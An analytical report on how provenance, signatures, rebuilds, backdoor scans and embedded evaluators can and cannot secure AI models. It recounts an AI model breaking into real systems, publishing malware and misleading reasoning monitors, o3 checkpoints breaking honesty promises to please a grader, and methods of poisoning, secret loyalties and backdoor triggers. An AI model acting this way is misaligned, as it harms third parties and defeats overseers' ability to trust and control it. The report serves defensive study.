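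Provenance can therefore help detect a secret loyalty. Auditors can search all the training data only if the developer has kept it, and a tamper-proof record makes it harder for an insider to leave out the poisoned part. This assumes that nothing enters training without being recorded and that the insider doesn't control the record. The auditors must also be able to recognize the poison. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model could not filter out the poisoned examples even after being told exactly how the attack worked.

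Deterrence works better here than against any other threat on the list. Employees have jobs and their freedom to lose, and a log can show which of them added a dataset. But a well-hidden loyalty keeps *d* low, and some insiders have less to fear:

- Executives can often override security controls, give a business reason for unusual access and influence the internal review. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* therefore advises developers to apply strict access rules to executives too.
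- Spies may have a foreign government's help. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers admit that they can't yet defend against insiders of this kind.

Requiring a second person to approve each new dataset or model release could prevent some attacks by a lone insider. A signed record can show that the approval took place, but not that the second person looked carefully.

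### An outsider poisons the training data

An attacker with no access to the developer's systems can put harmful content where the developer is likely to collect it. A hash can prevent anyone from substituting other content after collection, but it doesn't protect against content that was already harmful.

Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, which allowed users to get around the model's safety restrictions. A perfect provenance record would have listed the repositories correctly, but nobody would have had a reason to exclude them.

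Content filters can look for the poison itself, but they would have to be extraordinarily accurate. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and assume that 287,000 poisoned tokens would be enough for a backdoor, somewhat fewer than in the 250-document experiments. If a filter removed 99.9% of the poison, the attacker would have to supply

287,000 / 0.001 = 287 million tokens,

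which is only 0.00029% of the training text. The calculation assumes that a result from models with up to 13 billion weights still holds for one with 5 trillion.

Once somebody recognizes poisoned content, the developer can use provenance records to find other content from the same source and the models that trained on it. Repairing those models is harder. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of AI programming tools, points out that model weights, unlike an agent's memory, can't be checked entry by entry or rolled back to a clean state. A developer with a signed checkpoint from before the poisoning could return to it, but would have to repeat all the later training.

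Records of origin are a weak deterrent here, because an attacker can publish the text from a throwaway account. Outside attackers also can't tell whether their text will get past the filters or have the intended effect, and that uncertainty may deter them more than the records do.

### A model acquires unwanted goals without an attacker

A model can also learn goals that nobody intended or planted. The provenance record may then be complete and every signature valid, because nobody did anything improper.

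Reinforcement learning is a likely source of such goals. The model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. A model that tries to do good work and a model that tries to score well will behave identically as long as the grader rewards good work.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. One of their experiments went like this:

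1. They made two copies of the same version.
2. They trained the first copy on thousands of invented articles and memos, according to which the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
3. They trained the second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
4. They gave both copies a programming task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

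| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader seemed to reward completion | Broke it when the grader seemed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both versions broke the promise more often in the first condition than in the second, the opposite of what a model following its developer's wishes would have done. The difference was much larger for the late version. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on harmless matters of style, though the trend varied in strength between tests.

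In earlier tests on models trained to favor a known party, the method correctly identified that party. The results apply only to the kinds of task tested, and none of these versions was the finished o3 that OpenAI released.

A signature on the late version would have correctly shown that it came from OpenAI's intended training run, but the problem grew during that run. Provenance would not have prevented or detected the problem, though the researchers needed saved versions from known points in the run to make the comparison.

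Anthropic had a similar difficulty in September 2026 when it assessed four incidents from its cybersecurity tests. It had told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them, and they broke into real organizations' systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation.

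The researchers later showed other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from that session, one piece at a time. These copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems, while the model had clearly drawn that conclusion for about 1% during the incident. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and also considers the model reckless, but found no sign that it had goals beyond the assigned task.

Anthropic then searched its training data and records for the cause. It found examples of biased reasoning, but these did not become more common during training, and it did not identify a definitive root cause. An outside auditor with a signed copy of the same records would probably not find one either.

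Training records could help settle whether an unwanted loyalty was an accident. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model could identify its maker. A deliberately planted loyalty might look the same from outside. An auditor with a complete, tamper-proof training record could at least check whether anyone had trained the model to do this.

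Deterrence has no human target when the threat is a misaligned AI system, but Banerjee and Aarne include such systems among their possible attackers, with retraining or shutdown as the penalty. A model that understands this penalty might behave better, or it might learn to hide its behavior more carefully.

### An agent acts on false memories

An attacker can mislead an agent by getting false entries into the memory it consults before acting. Signatures block only entries that an outsider writes directly to the store, as long as the signing key is safe.

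Origin labels can prevent some harmful actions if they are correct and survive rewriting. Proof-of-Execution Memory can confirm that a safety step ran. A false statement that affects only the agent's answers can still get past these defenses.

A secret loyalty could also spread through shared memory. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an insider puts a password into the company's code or a system prompt. Each copy of the model that sees the password becomes loyal and passes it on to other copies. Shared memory would be a convenient way to pass it on, and each entry containing the password would be accurately labeled with the agent that wrote it. The labels would not stop the spread, but investigators could use them to trace it to the first entry.

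Recalling bad data works much better for agent memory than for model weights. An operator who discovers a bad source can delete the entries that came from it and everything derived from them, if the system recorded those links. Deterrence depends on who wrote the entry, since a signed log gives an employee with database access reason to worry but not the anonymous owner of a web page.

### An AI system is the authenticated author

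A signature can usually be traced to a person or organization that can be held responsible for the object. But an AI system can now write a program, get an account and publish it there. The record then names the right account, and the danger comes from the AI system that wrote the program.

Claude Mythos 5 did this on a small scale. PyPI requires an email address, so the model first tried to get a phone number to register one. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service, opened its own PyPI account and published three versions of its malicious package. It didn't need to steal a maintainer's key, so a rule that each package must come from its registered owner would not have stopped it.

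Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One system leaked credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

PyPI's records could lead only to a disposable account. The connection to Claude came from Anthropic's logs. The company found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, then discovered it had missed some and later searched about 481 million. Tracing an AI author therefore depends on the developer keeping complete logs and being willing to search them.

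Companies increasingly sign work that AI systems wrote in-house. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's amended securities filing. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing, adds that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic also estimates that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

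Anthropic's signature on a program still means that the company's release process approved it. It never meant that one person had written or understood every line, though a customer might reasonably have assumed that people had read most of the code. If engineers spent as much total time on review as in 2024, each line would now get about 1/45 as much review time, so tests, automated tools and other AI models presumably do much of the checking.

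The standards don't clearly provide for such an author. The highest level of SLSA's *Source*, the part of the specification that covers changes to source code, requires two "trusted persons", defined as humans, to agree to each change. An organization may exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that copies code between repositories, if no person acting alone can influence its identity or code.

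If an engineer submits code that Claude wrote and a colleague approves it, the record can satisfy the two-person rule without mentioning Claude. Treating Claude as a trusted robot would create a different problem, because a malicious web page can influence a language model without changing its code.

A second copy of Claude would be a poor substitute for the human reviewer for catching a backdoor or a secret loyalty, since both copies have the same weights. A secretly loyal model that helps build its successor could also pass the loyalty on, much as Thompson's compiler reproduced its hidden password. Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers and having the models check one another's work.

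Provenance helps with recalling compromised code only if the code comes from a varied enough set of models or people. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a compromised coding agent that has written nearly all new software for nine months before anyone finds out. The victims can't tell safe code from unsafe code and have to rewrite years of work. A record of which model wrote each change would let them list the suspect code, but the list would include almost all the new software from those nine months.

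Signatures can still deter the people who work with the model. An engineer who has to sign for Claude's work has a reason to read it. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for concerning behavior by insiders, "both human and AI".

### People overseeing AI see false media

People who oversee AI include a developer's monitoring staff, outside auditors and government officials. Somebody might show them a doctored recording of a safety test or a generated video of an accident that never happened, to get them to approve a dangerous system or shut down a safe one.

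C2PA credentials can reveal many changes to a signed file, but not whether the scene it records was staged. Their usefulness depends on an honest signer, a secure device and an overseer who knows which files should have a credential. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that people can circumvent provenance methods, but that the methods are still informative in many cases.

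Employees have a reason not to sign false recordings, because the signature is evidence against them. An anonymous forger can avoid leaving such evidence by not signing the file. If investigators find a forged file with a valid credential, they can use its certificate to look for other forgeries from the same device.

Overseers also rely on transcripts of what a model did, and these can mislead even if nobody has altered them. Anthropic's first account of the break-ins, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), attributed the attacks largely to Claude's belief that its targets were simulated. Anthropic based this on Claude's written reasoning, where Claude had said they were.

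In September the company said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's stated beliefs. It also tested new monitors that check a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A valid signature on the transcript would not have made the explanation inside any less misleading.

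### The threats compared

| Threat | Effect of provenance | Main assumption | Deterrence, recall and investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider alters or swaps weights | Prevents it | The attacker can't use the signing key or disable the check | Easy recall; finding the attacker takes access logs |
| An insider plants a backdoor or secret loyalty | Helps to detect and trace it | All training data enters a record that the insider doesn't control | Deters ordinary staff more than executives or spies |
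| An outsider poisons training data | Prevents changes after collection; otherwise only helps to trace the poison | Somebody recognizes the poison | Little deterrence; recall may require retraining |
| A model acquires unwanted goals without an attacker | Neither prevents nor detects it | The intended training produces the intended goals, which provenance can't show | Nobody to deter; saved checkpoints help researchers |
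| An agent acts on false memories | Prevents direct tampering and some harmful actions | Labels are correct and survive rewriting | Good recall if the system records derived entries |
| An AI system is the authenticated author | Helps to trace its work, but doesn't prevent harm | The developer logs what each model does | Deters the people who sign for the model; recall fails if one model wrote nearly everything |
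| Overseers see false media | Detects changes to signed files, but not staged scenes or misleading transcripts | The signer is honest and overseers expect a credential | Deters only signers whom investigators can identify |

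## Adding evidence of quality to evidence of origin

Someone who knows where a program or model came from still has to judge whether it is safe to use. Code reviewers, independent rebuilders, evaluators and scanning tools can inform that judgement, and they can sign their results much as a build platform signs provenance. Signing a result does not reveal harms that the method used cannot detect.

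### Records of code review

Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification, which SLSA (2025) released in November 2025, introduced the Source Track, a set of four levels for how a project manages changes to its code:

- Level 1: the project uses a version control system.
- Level 2: the code-hosting platform preserves the full history and records who made each change.
- Level 3: the platform enforces the project's own rules, such as passing certain tests before a change goes in.
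- Level 4: two trusted people agree to every change to a protected branch.

SLSA's Level 4 rules close some obvious loopholes. Approval must cover the final version, so an author can't add code after the review. Approval for one branch doesn't count for another. If a project switches a rule off, it can claim continuous enforcement only from when it switches the rule back on.

A user who demanded Level 4 would have rejected the Red Hat packages, which came from unreviewed branches. Level 4 would also have made the xz Utils attack harder, since Jia Tan would have needed a second approver. But one of the accounts that pressed for Jia Tan's promotion might have become that approver. SLSA requires the platform to display changes to text in readable form, but only recommends this for other files, such as the compressed data that hid most of the xz backdoor. Projects make no claims about code from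 before they adopted the track, so an older backdoor could remain.

### Verification summaries

Few users have time to check every attestation for every package they install. To produce a verification summary, one verifier checks an object and its attestations against a policy, then signs the decision. Everyone else checks only that signature. SLSA's *Verification summary* notes that this also lets producers keep their build process confidential, for instance to avoid revealing a security fix too early. For example, Oracle's *How to use Verification Summary Attestations* describes how a tool called Macaron checks the private build records of an Oracle software kit and issues a public summary.

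The user then relies on both the verifier and the policy. A mistake in either affects every user at once, and users who can't see the underlying records can't catch it. SLSA points out that a policy requiring the expected builder, repository and workflow would have accepted the malicious TanStack packages. A verifier applying that policy would have signed a summary approving them.

### Independent rebuilds

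A rebuilder takes the public source code, builds the package on separate machines and compares the result with the published file. If their digests match, the original build platform probably added nothing that wasn't in the source. A clean rebuild of TanStack's packages would have exposed the attack, because the poisoned cache existed only in the project's GitHub account.

The comparison works only if uncompromised builds produce identical files, so developers have to remove harmless differences, such as the time of the build. Matching files can still be malicious if the source contains malicious code, or if both builders downloaded the same compromised dependency or used the same compromised compiler, as in Thompson's attack.

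### Why models are harder to rebuild

Building a software package often takes minutes, while training a large model can occupy thousands of processors for months. Repeating the training run would take about as much computing as the original and require access to all the training data.

The arithmetic is another obstacle. Computers round most results, so the order of an addition can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits:

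(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

In the first line, the computer rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time. In the second, it rounds 100.8 up to 101. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different models of processor combine the parts in different orders. Proof-of-Learning has to tolerate the resulting rounding differences.

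In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed these differences from the training of a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Their company, Gensyn, wrote software that adds numbers in a fixed order on every type of chip. The software also calculates each random number from its position in the run and feeds in the data in the same order however many processors share the work. Anyone can replay a training step on a single ordinary computer and compare the result, bit for bit, with the published hash.

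Training took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs. In a speed test on the same hardware, standard software processed 5.2 times as many tokens per second as Gensyn's. Gensyn also hashed the model's state after every step, which raised the ratio to about 6.7.

No single auditor could feasibly replay the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many people to check individual steps. With about 400 billion training tokens and 4.7 million per step, there are roughly 85,000 steps. If 85,000 auditors each picked one at random, they would still miss about

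(1 − 1/85,000)⁸⁵'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

of them. Somebody therefore has to assign the steps.

A complete audit, like any check of every step, would expose undeclared data but would not expose poison in the declared data. Gensyn's arithmetic library is also proprietary, so auditors have to trust it, much as Thompson's users had to trust their compiler.

The speed penalty may not last. *CertiSum* (November 2026) describes training with four-bit numbers. Adding numbers this simple often requires no rounding, and without rounding, the order of addition doesn't affect the result. CertiSum identifies the sums that need no rounding and uses exact arithmetic for the rest. Training this way gave identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips and was often faster than training with the usual 16-bit numbers.

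*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made the training system for its V4 model deterministic from end to end. Determinism normally guarantees exact repetition only on the same kind of machine, so it helps a developer check its own work more than it helps an auditor with different chips. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes exact reproducibility as an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit. For the largest models, the cost of a second run and the secrecy of the data are likely to remain obstacles even after engineers make the arithmetic reproducible.

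### Bills of materials and signed evaluations

An AI bill of materials lists the parts of an AI system, such as its base model, datasets and software packages, ideally with a digest for each. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software inventories, have fields for models and datasets. Like other provenance records, the list helps people find and recall affected systems once somebody has discovered a poisoned dataset. The supplier usually writes the list, and checking the signature on it doesn't show whether the supplier left anything out.

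An evaluation attestation comes closer to a judgement of quality. It might record that the model with digest 91de... gave safe answers to 940 of 1,000 test questions. To be useful, it should also give the test version, the system prompt, the tools available to the model and the number of attempts.

The signature proves that the evaluator reported this score for this model. The score could still mislead if the model had trained on the test questions or detected that it was being tested. A developer could also commission five evaluations and publish only the best one.

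Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks that companies report. Apollo Research (2026) argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that testing only a model's final version would have missed recent incidents that arose earlier in development. Companies often use models internally long before releasing them.

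### Scanning models for backdoors

A malware scanner can find harmful code in a model's files, but Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoor in the weights is harder to find because it is learned behavior, not code. Microsoft researchers published a scanner for such backdoors in February 2026. According to *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples, so they sometimes reproduce the trigger when they generate text freely. They also behave in recognizable ways when the trigger is present, so the scanner can test candidate triggers found in that text.

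According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, a false-negative rate of 12.2%. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be over 20%. In a harder test, it found a working trigger in most of the six models that wrote insecure code.

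By Bayes' rule, a clean scan multiplies the odds of a backdoor by about 0.12 if false alarms are rare. A risk of 1 in 1,000 would fall to about 1 in 8,200. But these figures apply only to backdoors like those in the test, most of which had a fixed trigger phrase.

Other triggers may leave far fewer traces. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 freely generated texts was related to it, so a scanner that relies on leaked triggers would have had little evidence to use. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that activate when somebody fine-tunes the model, or when several short pieces of text appear at different points in a conversation.

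Two methods from later in 2026 don't depend on leaked text:

| Method | What it examines | Missed backdoors | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Text that the model generates, and its response to possible triggers | 5 of 41 models | Triggers without a fixed phrase |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) | The weights of small fine-tuned models | None of those in the paper | Flagged two clean models trained at a different learning rate |
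| *SpecGuard* (2026) | How well a small helper model predicts the main model's answers | 0.0–0.3% of queries with a trigger looked clean | A helper model with the same backdoor |

SpecGuard's low figure comes from tests against attacks that almost always worked when the trigger was present. SpecGuard runs only while the model is in use, so it can stop a harmful answer but can't certify a model before release. None of these methods could detect every backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some can evade any efficient test.

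### The evaluator's access and independence

A second evaluator could sign a statement that the first did good work, but then users would have to judge the second. This regress ends only when users can examine the evidence themselves or decide to rely on an evaluator. An evaluator they rely on becomes a trust anchor, and its competence, access and independence matter more than its signature.

AI companies began giving outside evaluators much more access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* said that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside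 the company.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of the agreements at OpenAI, which Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Six weeks with selected models and records | Six people for four months, within agreed limits |
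| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models that are only in internal use | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| What the evaluator may disclose | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how that affected the conclusions | How redactions affected the conclusions |

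Apollo Research also can't publish what OpenAI's employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) allow Apollo to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm a statement. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce will study at least one internal model, but only OpenAI and an oversight committee of the OpenAI foundation's board will see those results.

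Redactions can remove most of what a reader would need to check a conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning behind them on trust.

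METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that METR is too close to Anthropic, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Public disagreement between METR and Anthropic is some evidence that they aren't too close, but it doesn't answer the objection about authority.

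Funding raises a similar problem. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company considers pooled or government funding better. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it.

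Cotra, who works on such investigations at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can judge their work. Companies would then find it harder to get away with hiring a lenient evaluator. The redactions in METR's November report show how much companies can still limit what evaluators publish.

### A release policy worked through

SLSA (2025) has demonstrated a policy that combines attestations about a program's source and build and issues a single verification summary. A company could extend this approach to AI models. Suppose a trucking company uses an AI agent to plan routes, and it accepts a new version of the agent only with these signed statements:

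| Statement | Signed by | What it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Two people reviewed every change to the software | The code-hosting platform | Code from an unreviewed branch |
| The expected Level 3 platform built the software from the main branch | The build platform | A poisoned build cache |
| A separate build gave an identical file | An independent rebuilder | Malware added during the build |
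| These are the approved weights, wrapper and system prompt | The model's developer | A swapped model or edited prompt |
| Auditors replayed every training step on the listed data | The auditors | Undeclared training data |
| The model passed a backdoor scan and a safety evaluation | An evaluator that the developer neither chose nor paid | Known types of backdoor and unsafe behavior |

The developer also supplies a signed bill of materials in case of a recall. A verifier compares digests to check that all the statements refer to the same release, and also checks that none is out of date. It then signs a verification summary, which the trucking company checks before installing the agent. Hardly any commercial model could meet the training requirement today, so most companies could not adopt this policy.

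An attacker could still get a harmful model through such a scheme. Suppose the owner of a quarry wants overloaded trucks to use a nearby bridge. Before a model developer collects its training data, the owner posts several hundred ordinary-looking messages on a public trucking forum, written so that a model trained on them will call the bridge safe for any load whenever a route starts at the quarry. Nobody has shown that a few hundred messages could plant such a specific belief in a large commercial model, but the experiments with 250 poisoned documents make the possibility worth considering.

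The developer's data record correctly identifies the forum, and the hashes match. The auditors replay every step and get identical weights. The scanner looks mainly for fixed phrases, and none of the evaluator's questions mention the quarry. Every statement in the table is true, every signature is valid, and the verifier approves the release.

Adding more tests helps less when they fail for the same reason. If the scan misses 12% of backdoors and the evaluation misses 20%, together they would miss only 2.4%, provided that their failures were unrelated. Here both fail because nobody thought to ask about the quarry. The company would be better protected if the agent had to look up the bridge's limit in the county's database before every trip, whatever limit the model itself would give.
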